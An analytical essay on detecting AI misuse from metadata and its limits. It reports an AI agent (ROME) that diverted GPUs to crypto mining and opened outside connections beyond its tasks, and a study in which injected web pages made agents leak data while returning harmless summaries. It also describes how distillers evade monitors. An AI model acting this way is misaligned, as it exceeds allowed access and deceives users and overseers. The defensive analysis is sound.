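*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studied how instructions hidden in a web page can make an approved agent leak data without its user noticing. In the experiment, the user asked only for a summary, and the agent could return a harmless one while sending private information to an outside server.

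This happened in about 89% of 480 runs. Safety checks that examined only the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, but the researchers could see the leaks in the record of outgoing requests. They found that limiting which websites the agent could contact worked much better than adding warnings to its instructions.

The agent ran on a small open model with seven billion parameters, and the researchers put the secret information directly in the text it was working on. A stronger model with better protections could leak at a very different rate. The researchers also controlled the server that received the data, so they knew which requests were leaks. A company would have to find the leaks among its agents' ordinary web requests, and encryption would usually hide the contents, so the main clue would be an unfamiliar destination.

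The experiment is still a good reason to monitor network traffic even where the company can read every answer, because the harmful action appeared only in the traffic.

### What a cloud host can tell about a job

A cloud host may not be able to see a customer's text or program, but it can measure how hard the chips are working. In 2022, MIT researchers released such measurements from more than 3,000 jobs that trained known types of neural network, as the *MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. The task was to identify the type of network from records of each graphics chip's activity, memory use, temperature and power draw.

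Later the same year, Matthew Weiss and colleagues reported more than 95% accuracy on this data, about five percentage points better than earlier attempts. Different networks leave recognisable patterns because they alternate between calculation and moving data in different ways.

The result shows that chip measurements can reveal a lot about a job's technical design, but not that they can reveal its purpose. A hospital looking for tumours and a government looking for faces in a crowd could train the same type of image network, and the chips would behave much the same. The classifier also chose from a list of known types, as in most traffic fingerprinting, and all the jobs ran on one computing centre's machines. A commercial host would have to deal with unfamiliar programs and with several jobs sharing a machine.

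Sealed hardware could reduce this information further. Meta's paper says its graphics chips lock their detailed performance counters in sealed mode. Power draw and overall activity remain available, but coarse readings would blur the rapid changes that help distinguish one network from another.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud hosts help governments oversee the largest AI projects by securing their machines, keeping records, verifying what customers do and acting against those who break the rules. The proposal does not require hosts to know a job's purpose. The researchers argue that hosts can use information they largely already have to determine whether a job is training a model or running one, and how much computing it has used.

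The amount of computing is fairly easy to estimate:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

A customer who rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses 40% of their capacity for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about a third of the 10²⁶ reporting threshold that a 2023 US executive order set for most large models. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

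Such a threshold can identify very large training runs, but it is almost useless for finding people who misuse a finished model. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters would therefore need about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to write a million tokens, which is one 500-millionth of the threshold. Many harmful tasks would require far fewer tokens than that.

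The proposal also raises privacy problems, which Heim and colleagues acknowledge. The size and timing of a training run can be a trade secret, and some of the largest hosts sell AI models that compete with their customers' own. A government that receives reports on large AI jobs could later demand reports on smaller ones, or on particular customers. Heim and colleagues favour targeted oversight based on information that is not confidential, which would not affect most customers. This addresses some of the privacy problems, but a record of who is training what, and when, is sensitive even without the code or data.

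### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Network alerts helped uncover one of the clearest cases of an AI agent misusing computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025), by researchers linked to Alibaba, describes the training of an agent called ROME. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

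The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts returned at irregular times over several training runs. The researchers compared the alert times with their own records and found that the traffic occurred while the agent was running code and using tools. The agent had diverted graphics chips to mining and opened a connection to an outside address, though neither was part of its tasks.

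The firewall flagged the mining traffic without access to the agent's reasoning. Such traffic is relatively easy to detect because it differs from what a training server normally sends. High chip use would have been a much weaker clue, since training servers are expected to be busy. The researchers needed their records of the agent's actions to find the cause. A cloud host with only the firewall alerts could have warned the lab that its servers seemed to be mining, but could not have known whether an employee, an intruder or the model itself was responsible.

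## What happens to the signals when misusers adapt

The mining traffic from Alibaba's servers was easy to spot, but people who misuse AI models can work out what a provider looks for and change what they do. Suppose a provider finds that one kind of misuse usually produces answers of about 2,000 tokens and sets an alert for anything over 1,500. Misusers can avoid the alert by asking the model for shorter answers.

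Padding can also work against the provider when a misuser adds irrelevant text or extra requests. Padding that the provider adds against eavesdroppers doesn't affect its own records, but its counts include the misuser's padding. Those counts are still exact, but they no longer measure only the misuse.

### Which signals are costly to change

Some signals are part of the misuse itself, while others are incidental. Someone distilling a model needs many answers, so they can't reduce volume without losing some of the data they want. But someone who wants one piece of dangerous advice usually doesn't care whether the answer has 300 tokens or 600.

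| Misuse | Hard to give up | Easier to change |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Total number of answers | Requests per account |
| Use of a stolen key | Some extra cost to the owner | Hours of use |
| Making a model reason too long to run up a bill | Number of reasoning tokens | Wording of the hidden text |
| Hacking many targets with AI agents | Total work the agents do | Speed of requests |
| One request for dangerous advice | Nothing that metadata would show | Length and timing of the answer |

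At $10 per million output tokens, padding one answer with 500 extra tokens costs half a cent, but padding each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would cost about $755,000. That would discourage a distiller who pays for the tokens, but not one who uses stolen API keys.

Even in distillation, where the total number of answers may be hard to reduce, a provider sees that total only if it knows which accounts belong together. A million requests from one account are conspicuous, but they are easy to miss when spread across 20,000 accounts that send 50 each. To spread them this way, someone has to open, pay for and replace the accounts.

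Distillers may also need less volume than they now use. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than distillers collected in the campaigns it discovered. Distillers may therefore have used high volumes partly because they had met little resistance.

### How known campaigns changed their behaviour

Public reports describe misusers who hid among ordinary customers and replaced the access they lost. In February 2026, Anthropic described a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Such networks spread their traffic between Anthropic's service and other companies' clouds, and opened new accounts when Anthropic banned old ones. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

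The NSA, CISA and FBI found that Chinese AI companies automatically switched to another access route when a provider blocked one. Some of the intermediaries the companies used also automatically disguised customers' metadata, so a provider could not rely on the metadata it received.

Output length and response time are much less informative when many customers share one account. In one case that Anthropic investigated, someone used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The application took about an hour, so it was a small part of a usage record that combined all the customers' activity.

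Some misusers test a provider's safeguards before they begin. One AI lab sent Anthropic more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used those that worked in a larger campaign. A fixed rule is especially vulnerable to such testing because it gives the same result every time.

These cases support the view that misusers first change the signals that are easiest to alter. They don't show how often adaptation succeeds, because a provider can describe only the campaigns it eventually found.

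### What disguise costs someone who copies a model

In their survey of model copying, Zhao and colleagues judge that detectors based on query patterns work well against large numbers of structured requests but may work less well against attackers who imitate normal requests. *ADS-C* (2026) calls such monitoring futile against attackers whose data resemble ordinary requests. Neither assessment accounts for how much attackers lose by imitating ordinary users.

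Khilar (2026) measured that loss in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. He used real chat logs and replaced 50 accounts in each weekly sample with accounts that worked together to copy a model. Each of these sent about as many requests as an ordinary account, so they could not be identified by volume per account. The detectors used the content of the requests to find groups of accounts with unusually similar subjects.

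Detectors that examined one account at a time caught these campaigns in at most 1% of weeks. Three detectors that compared accounts caught 86% to 100% of the campaigns that used standard maths questions. When half of each account's requests were ordinary chat prompts, two of the three caught nothing. The third checks whether several accounts' subjects differ from normal in the same direction, regardless of how far. It still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the setup.

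Khilar then trained a small model on 3,000 answers from each kind of campaign and tested it on school maths problems.

| Requests in the campaign | Improvement in the copy's score | Weeks in which the best detector caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maths questions | 10.4 points | 100% |
| Half maths questions, half ordinary prompts | 7.6 points | 50–57% in the main test |
| Maths questions rewritten to resemble real users' prompts | 4.4 points | Evaded all detectors |
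| Real users' prompts, with more maths than usual | 2.2 points | At most 4% |

The campaigns that evaded every detector kept at most 42% of the improvement. The ordinary prompts taught the model nothing about maths, and the copier had few prompts that were both useful and convincing.

The exact percentage deserves little weight, because Khilar tested one very small model on 400 problems, and campaigns that evaded detection gained it only 4 to 18 more correct answers. Disguise also hindered copying only when the copier needed many answers to teach the model something new. A different small model that already had the skill gained 9.8 points from 100 maths questions and nothing more from 900, and disguised requests worked just as well for it.

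Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their detector, which compares batches of prompts. When a copier chose requests that looked more normal, detection of batches with 5% copying fell from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy at judging film reviews also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. Since guessing would score about 50%, the copy lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The detector still caught every batch with at least 10% copying.

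Both experiments support the idea that giving up some signals sets misusers back, but those signals are the subjects of the requests. A monitor limited to length, timing and volume has less information, and disguising these three signals might set the copier back much less.

### Delay and slow growth

Imitating normal users often delays detection instead of preventing it. For a detector that combines evidence from independent weeks, Khilar gives the average time to detection as approximately

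weeks = ln(1 ÷ false-alarm rate) ÷ D

where D measures how much the detector's weekly scores differ with and without the campaign. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the top of the fraction is 4.6. If D is 1, detection takes about five weeks, and if better imitation reduces D to 0.1, it takes about 46. A distiller who needs only three months of answers would have finished long before then.

The formula also relies on an accurate baseline of normal traffic. Many detectors build this baseline from recent weeks, so a campaign that grows slowly can become part of it. In Khilar's test, slow growth reduced the best detector's success from 98% to 32%, and the other two fell to 2% and zero. He recommends keeping fixed copies of older traffic for comparison. A volume threshold based on recent averages would have the same weakness, although he did not test one.

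### When the requests come from real users

Distillers with customers of their own do not have to write convincing requests. When Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude, those requests were real. Khilar shows why this could defeat any monitor that relies on the requests alone. If ordinary groups of accounts sometimes behave exactly like the campaign, then

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate ÷ share of weeks with such an ordinary group

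Suppose an ordinary group that looks the same as the campaign appears in one week in five, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks. No test can then catch the campaign in more than 5% of weeks, because one that did would flag the ordinary group often enough to push false alarms above 1%. Likewise, if the metadata (lengths, times and volumes) is the same for both groups, more computing or a better classifier won't help.

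In practice, they might not be exactly the same, because a relay may put several people's conversations through one account or pass on only the requests most useful for training. Khilar did not simulate relays, so it is unknown how visible these differences would be.

### Combining signals and linking accounts

Providers can respond by combining several signals. Zhao and colleagues report that combining techniques can improve detection, and that methods that follow behaviour over time do better against sophisticated attackers but take longer to learn what is normal. Adding signals helps most when at least one is hard for a misuser to change. A misuser could easily change all the signals in a detector that combines answer length, time of day and prompt length.

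Links between accounts are more promising because they can reveal the total volume again. The orthopoxvirus account had a randomly generated email address and used anonymising infrastructure in the United States, as a privacy-conscious customer might. But its operators had also logged in through the same proxy servers as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned, which is much harder to explain innocently.

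Khilar's experiment suggests how much a few links could help. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, his method found 96% to 100% of the full set. For a campaign of 50 accounts, that means starting with 15 and ending with at least 48. These results are optimistic because he gave the method the campaign's size and set its thresholds using the test data. Without any known accounts, he found no usable detector when the campaign made up 2.5% or less of all accounts. A large provider would face much smaller shares, since 50 accounts among 100,000 is 0.05%.

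Switching accounts can create a signal too. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspected group at random times and checking whether other accounts take over its work. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its requests to other accounts. But it also flagged honest teams that had backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time, and it took 12 weeks. The provider would also slow down customers who might have done nothing wrong.

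### Sharing information between companies

One company's records may show only a small part of an operation. If someone makes 600 requests a day and splits them equally among six providers, each provider sees only 100. The providers could recover the total by comparing records, but only if they could tell that the six accounts belonged to the same operator.

The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities, and used other companies' models to suggest short replies, check photos and create profile pictures. Any of these tasks alone could be part of a lawful app. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI labs and worked with them to disrupt the operation.

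In February, Anthropic also said that it had identified some of the distillers with help from industry partners, who had seen them on their own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning. The attempt began in early July 2026, when several of the campaigns against Claude were also active. Comparing the two companies' records could show whether any of the same operators were involved.

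The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the intermediaries that connect customers to several models. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that the White House plans to share information about foreign distillation with American AI companies and help them coordinate. The case for pooling this information is strong in principle, and the dating apps are a good example. But no company has published how many more misusers it found this way or how many innocent customers it flagged.

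If providers pool their records, a customer wrongly suspected by one might lose access to several. Shared records of network addresses, payment details and activity times would also reveal a lot about lawful customers. Providers can reduce this risk by sharing only details of confirmed misuse, but then they may miss operations that no single provider has recognised.

### Making misuse more expensive

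A provider can also make misuse less rewarding without identifying every misuser. Some evidence suggests that this works. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after Fable's safeguards made the attempts less effective. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and an American competitor's leading model, which they considered less well protected.

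The large fall in extracted reasoning that Anthropic reported in October is further evidence that safeguards can make distillation less rewarding. Identity checks can also make distillation harder, because a network that replaces banned accounts has to pass a check for each new one. Anthropic has strengthened its checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, categories that people often exploited to open fraudulent accounts.

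Altering the answers given to suspected distillers is less certain to work. The American agencies recommend it, but they also report that the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking answer quality and detecting such countermeasures.

Copiers may also rewrite answers before training on them, to remove hidden marks that would identify the source. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* by paraphrasing answers or translating them into French and back. They found that weakening the marks could also make the model trained on the rewritten answers less capable.

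### The missing tests of metadata

Almost none of this research tests a misuse monitor that uses only metadata. Of the ten defences in the benchmark with the rewritten answers, three examine the text of requests and the other seven alter answers or test finished models. Rewriting answers after collecting them leaves the requests unchanged, so it would not affect a monitor of request times or lengths.

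*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) tests a detector that looks for attacks in the messages agents exchange with their tools. Using only metadata, without the content of those messages, the detector scored 0.64, meaning that if given one attack and one ordinary session, it would give the attack the higher score 64% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time, so the detector has little accuracy to lose when attackers adapt.

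The experiments on hiding traffic from eavesdroppers don't show what happens when misusers adapt. They changed packets on the network, but a misuser would have to change the requests or answers themselves, and might pay for every extra token or lose useful text by asking for shorter answers. A proper test would use only the counts and times in a provider's records to measure how much padding or truncation reduces detection, and would also measure how much money or useful text the misuser would lose. It would need to include lawful customers who have their own reasons to write long prompts or ask for short answers, since a monitor adjusted to catch disguised misuse might start flagging them.

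## How rare misuse limits the value of an alert

Even a detector that makes few mistakes can be wrong in nearly all its alerts if it looks for something rare. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Multiplying the base rate of misuse by the detection rate gives the share of all requests that are misuse and raise an alert. Multiplying the share of requests that are innocent by the false-positive rate gives the share that are innocent and raise one. When misuse is rare, the false-positive rate must be no higher than about the base rate for at least half of the alerts to be correct.

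*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Among a million people, the test would find 99 of the 100 who are sick, but 9,999 healthy people would also test positive.

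### Why false alarms decide whether a detector is useful

Axelsson applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for intrusions. He imagined a small office with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion would affect ten records, so 20 of the million records would show an intrusion.

A detector that caught every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 innocent records would have a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, its precision would fall to 58%. If it caught every intrusion but raised one false alarm per 1,000 innocent records, its precision would be about 2%. Missing 30% of intrusions therefore lowers precision much less than a hundredfold rise in false alarms.

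False alarms also affect the people who respond to them. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations and paper mills and on large ships that suggest most people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. He had no such experiments from computer security, but he expected staff who saw 100 false alarms for every two real ones to stop paying attention and miss real intrusions that the software had caught.

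A provider today can have a language model read each flagged conversation first, so staff time is less of a limit than it was in 2000. This works only if the provider is allowed to read the conversation.

### A benchmark result in ordinary traffic

In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, a classifier looked for adversarial requests among six kinds of encrypted conversation. The adversarial requests are almost certainly category C6, because the researchers list them sixth, and the labels for code and mathematics, C2 and C3, also match their places in the list.

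For C6, precision was 66.4% and recall was 71.2%. In a test with 100 conversations of each kind, the classifier would raise about 107 alerts for C6, of which 71 would be correct and 36 false. With 500 conversations of other kinds in the test, the false-positive rate would be about 7.2%.

The table shows what the same classifier would do with a million requests if misuse were rarer than in the benchmark.

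| Share of requests that are misuse | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | False-positive rate at which half of alerts would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 (the benchmark) | 119,000 | 60,000 | 66.4% | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,100 | 71,000 | 9.1% | 0.72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 710 | 72,000 | 1.0% | 0.07% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 71 | 72,000 | 0.1% | 0.007% |

If one request in 10,000 is misuse, a million requests would produce 71 correct alerts and about 72,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 1,000 would be correct. Detecting all 100 misuse requests would add only 29 correct alerts and would not reduce the false ones. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 7 in 100,000, roughly a thousandth of the classifier's actual rate.

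The 7.2% is also an average over the other five kinds of request. The classifier mistook 12.1% of technical explanations and 9.1% of logic puzzles for adversarial requests, so the average for the remaining three kinds must have been about 5%. A service whose customers mostly wanted technical explanations would get about 120,000 false alerts per million requests. A provider therefore can't assume that a benchmark's false-positive rate applies to its own customers.

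### How common misuse is

The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption. Misuse reports often give the number of cases a company found, but calculating a base rate also requires the total number of requests. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. For a provider that handles a billion requests a day, that would be about one request in 600. Requests for help with a biological weapon are probably much rarer, so a provider needs a separate estimate for each kind of misuse.

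WhatsApp banned two million accounts a month in 2019, about one for every 750 users, which is closer to a published rate of misuse. But the figure is a share of users rather than messages, includes mistaken bans, and leaves out abuse that WhatsApp missed.

Even a good detector's precision depends heavily on whether the base rate is one in 600 or one in 10,000. A detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the upper limit that Anthropic reports for its distillation classifiers, would have a precision of about 63% at the higher base rate and 9% at the lower one.

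*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, because the true rate is rarely known precisely. In one of its examples, 1% of interactions are attacks, and a defence stops 90% of them but also interferes with 1% of honest interactions, so its precision is 47.6%. If attacks were ten times rarer, the defence could interfere with only 0.1% of honest interactions if it were to keep almost the same precision.

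### A projected precision of 100%

McDonald and Bar Or projected how well their attack would work if there were 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they report 100% precision at thresholds where the attack catches between 5% and 20% of the money laundering conversations. For eight of these models, precision stays at 100% even when the attack catches half of them.

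For four others, precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm can explain this drop. If the test included n background conversations and the attack wrongly flagged one, the false-positive rate would be 1/n, and the projected precision would be

precision = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10,000 ÷ n)

This equals 10.5% when n is about 2,340. The researchers do not state how many background conversations were in the test, so 2,340 is an inference. But it is almost exactly a fifth of their 11,716 background questions, and they held back a fifth of the money-laundering wordings. The 3.8% and 2.8% elsewhere in the same column also fit, since three and four false alarms in a test of this size would produce them.

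In a test this small, the projected precision at 50% recall could only be 100% or at most 10.5%. A false alarm on one background question could therefore make an otherwise perfect attack appear nearly useless for mass surveillance. One false alarm would also explain why precision for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers fell from 100% at 5% recall to 2.3% at 10%.

### What zero errors can establish

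The false-positive rate could be above zero even with no false alarms among 2,340 conversations. If the true rate were 0.128%, or about one in 780, a test of this size would still have a 5% chance of showing none. Statisticians often use this rate as an upper limit, and can estimate it quickly by dividing three by the number of cases.

The table compares the projection with what this upper limit would imply for an attack that catches 20% of the target conversations.

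| Other conversations for each target | Precision if the false-positive rate is zero | Precision if it is 0.128% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 94% |
| 100 | 100% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1.5% |

The test is therefore good evidence that the attack would work on someone who often asks about the target subject, but it can't establish that the attack would work when only one conversation in 10,000 is about that subject. To be reasonably sure that at least half of the alerts would be correct at that ratio, the researchers would need to test about 150,000 background conversations without a false alarm. Even if the attack had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 background questions, the lower limit for precision (the share of alerts that are correct) would be only about 7%.

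These limits also assume that the background questions resemble real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating from the test to a much more extreme ratio, and that real results would depend on the traffic, the mix of topics and changes in the data. They write that "conservative interpretation is warranted", but consider the consistency across models a sign of genuine risk. That consistency is some evidence that the attack doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one model. But all the models answered questions from the same collection, so any weakness in it affects all the results.

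Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, interprets a count of zero false positives more cautiously. The software company ImproveIT Solutions commissioned the study, which tested a commercial filter that checks messages for signs of fraud and abuse. For payment fraud, the filter flagged none of about 115 harmless English messages. The simple estimate of its precision is therefore 100%, but Tuzhykov also calculates a conservative lower limit from the lowest plausible recall and the highest plausible false-positive rate. If 1% of messages were harmful, that limit would be about 20%.

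### Judging accounts instead of requests

A provider can reduce false alarms by looking at many requests from the same account. Suppose the classifier from the benchmark examines 20 requests from each of a million accounts, 100 of which belong to misusers who send only misuse requests. It would raise an average of about 14 alerts for a misuser's account and between one and two for an innocent one.

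This detector, though almost useless for single requests, would work very well for accounts if its errors were independent of each other. By flagging only accounts with at least ten alerts, the provider would catch about 99 of the 100 misusers and wrongly flag, on average, fewer than one of the 999,900 innocent accounts.

However, errors are unlikely to be independent, because customers tend to send similar requests repeatedly. Suppose that one innocent account in 1,000 does work, such as lawful security testing, that the classifier cannot distinguish from misuse. The provider would then flag about 990 of these accounts as well as the 99 misusers, so only 9% of the flagged accounts would belong to misusers. This group would add only 0.07 percentage points to the false-positive rate for single requests, so a test that reported only that rate could easily miss the problem.

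Smaller differences between customers also matter. If a customer asked only for technical explanations, which the classifier got wrong 12% of the time, they would be about 100 times as likely to reach ten alerts as a customer whose requests had the average error rate.

Checking the same message again adds little evidence. When Tuzhykov ran all 2,332 test messages through the filter three times, its decision changed for only 3.2% of them. A filter that wrongly flags a customer's standard message will probably do so every time the customer sends it, so 20 alerts from that message are little better evidence than one.

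Pooling also depends on misuse making up a large share of an account's requests. If only one of a misuser's 20 requests were misuse, the account would average 2.1 alerts, compared with 1.4 for an innocent account. Many innocent accounts would have three or more alerts by chance.

McDonald and Bar Or expect the attack to become more reliable when an eavesdropper can link several conversations to one person, even for models that reveal less in a single conversation, but they did not test this. If the attack confuses questions about tax law with questions about money laundering, linking conversations could also make a tax student look more suspicious with each one.

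### What happened to website fingerprinting outside the laboratory

Researchers have studied a similar attack, website fingerprinting, for much longer on Tor, a network that hides which websites people visit by sending their encrypted traffic through three relays. The attacker watches the traffic between a user and Tor and tries to recognise the site from the size, timing and direction of packets. Before 2014, researchers had reported success rates above 90% on a list of 100 pages.

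*A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014) tested attacks trained under conditions that differed from the user's. Random guessing among the 100 pages in the test would be right 1% of the time.

| Difference between training and use | Accuracy under the same conditions | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| User loads a second page at almost the same time | 77% | 10% |
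| Training in Leuven, user in New York | 67% | 9% |
| Training in Singapore, user in New York | 76% | 69% |
| User has a much older version of the Tor browser | 76% | 16% |

Accuracy also fell below 50% in less than ten days, as the pages changed. The small loss between Singapore and New York may be due to similar connections, since both machines were in data centres of the same company, while the machine in Leuven was on a university network.

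In another test, the attack was used to recognise visits to four popular home pages among visits to tens of thousands of other pages. It caught 80% of the visits to the four pages and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the others, so it was right more than 90% of the time. But if people were equally likely to visit any of 30,000 pages, visits to those four would be so rare that only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

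People visit some pages more often than others. In browsing records from 80 paid participants in a simulated workplace, the four home pages made up about 3.5% of visits, and this higher share raises the precision to 53%. For four less popular pages, which made up 0.5% of visits, the paper reports a precision of 0.13%, but its formula gives about 13%, so the published figure is probably an error. The same attack can therefore look useless or fairly effective depending on which pages the attacker wants to monitor.

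In *Online Website Fingerprinting*, Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) tested a website fingerprinting attack on genuine traffic from one of Tor's exit relays, the last relay before a website. The attack was more than 95% accurate when it monitored five popular sites, but less than 80% accurate with 25 sites and less than 60% with 100. They also compared ways of training an attack to pick out visits to five monitored sites. For the most favourable set of five, average precision was 0.52 after training on genuine traffic and 0.03 after training on visits by an automated browser, as in most laboratory studies. For some other sets, training on genuine traffic gave an average precision of only 0.02 to 0.11.

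Later results are better for the attacker. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, ran a guard relay, the first relay that a user's traffic reaches. They mixed automated visits to monitored pages with real background traffic. Their best attack, trained in Australia and tested on visits from Canada, had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 92.2% with ten other visits for every monitored one. The background traffic in the test was a month newer than in training.

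This is strong evidence that such attacks can work outside a laboratory, but only when monitored visits make up 9% of the total. The published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. If there were 10,000 other visits for every monitored one, only about 3% of alerts would be correct at the same threshold.

Their experiment also suggests that the direction of traffic is a more reliable signal than its timing. The best attack used only direction. Another method, which also used timing, had a precision of 98% when its training data included both Australia and Canada, but only 9% when it was trained in Australia and the visits came from Canada. Shadbeh and colleagues found more generally that methods without timing were much more robust to changes in the network.

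AI traffic probably varies in similar ways. People use several services at once, connect from different networks and switch to new models every few months, so an eavesdropper has to keep collecting new training data. A provider already has real traffic, but it also needs confirmed cases of misuse to learn from, and it may have few.

### What an alert can justify

How precise an alert needs to be depends on what the provider does with it. Acting on an alert is worthwhile on average if the precision is above

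break-even precision = cost of a mistaken action ÷ (cost of a mistaken action + benefit of a correct one)

Suppose a correct response to misuse prevents $1,000 of harm. The costs below are invented, but they show how much the required precision can differ.

| Response | Cost if the alert is wrong | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|
| A closer look | $5 of staff time | 0.5% |
| A temporary rate limit | $100 in delays for the customer | 9% |
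| A ban | $10,000 in lost business for the customer | 91% |

When one request in 10,000 is misuse, the benchmark classifier's precision is 0.1%, which at these prices is too low to justify even a closer look at each alert. If each check took five minutes, its 72,000 alerts would take about 6,000 hours to review, or three years for one person. Reviewers would also intrude on the privacy of tens of thousands of innocent people by reading their conversations.

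An automated second check of the flagged conversations could make the number of alerts manageable. If it recognised 90% of the misuse and wrongly passed on 1% of the rest, staff would receive about 64 correct alerts and 720 false ones. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. A provider can also limit checks to areas where misuse is more likely or more harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only high-value decisions, which can raise the base rate. It also argues that a call to confirm a large transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls.

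Even a weak alert may be worth investigating when the possible harm is very serious. If the provider has time to investigate, it should not ban anyone on such an alert, because checking first could avoid most of the damage to innocent customers. This applies even if the formula would justify banning 99 innocent customers along with one misuser to prevent $1 million of harm.

A rate limit makes sense for a stronger but still uncertain suspicion, particularly when the misuse needs many requests. It slows a distiller while the provider investigates, and the provider can lift it if the customer has a good explanation. It does little against someone who needs only one answer. A ban needs much stronger evidence, such as the content of the requests or links to accounts the provider has confirmed as fraudulent.

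A provider or host that can't read the content has fewer ways to check an alert. It can ask the customer to explain the activity or prove their identity, but a thief or a reseller may answer convincingly, and an honest customer may not want to reveal what they are working on.

Governments that monitor their citizens may accept much lower precision than AI providers, because the people they wrongly suspect bear most of the harm. An alert too weak to justify a provider's ban could still lead a government to search someone's phone.
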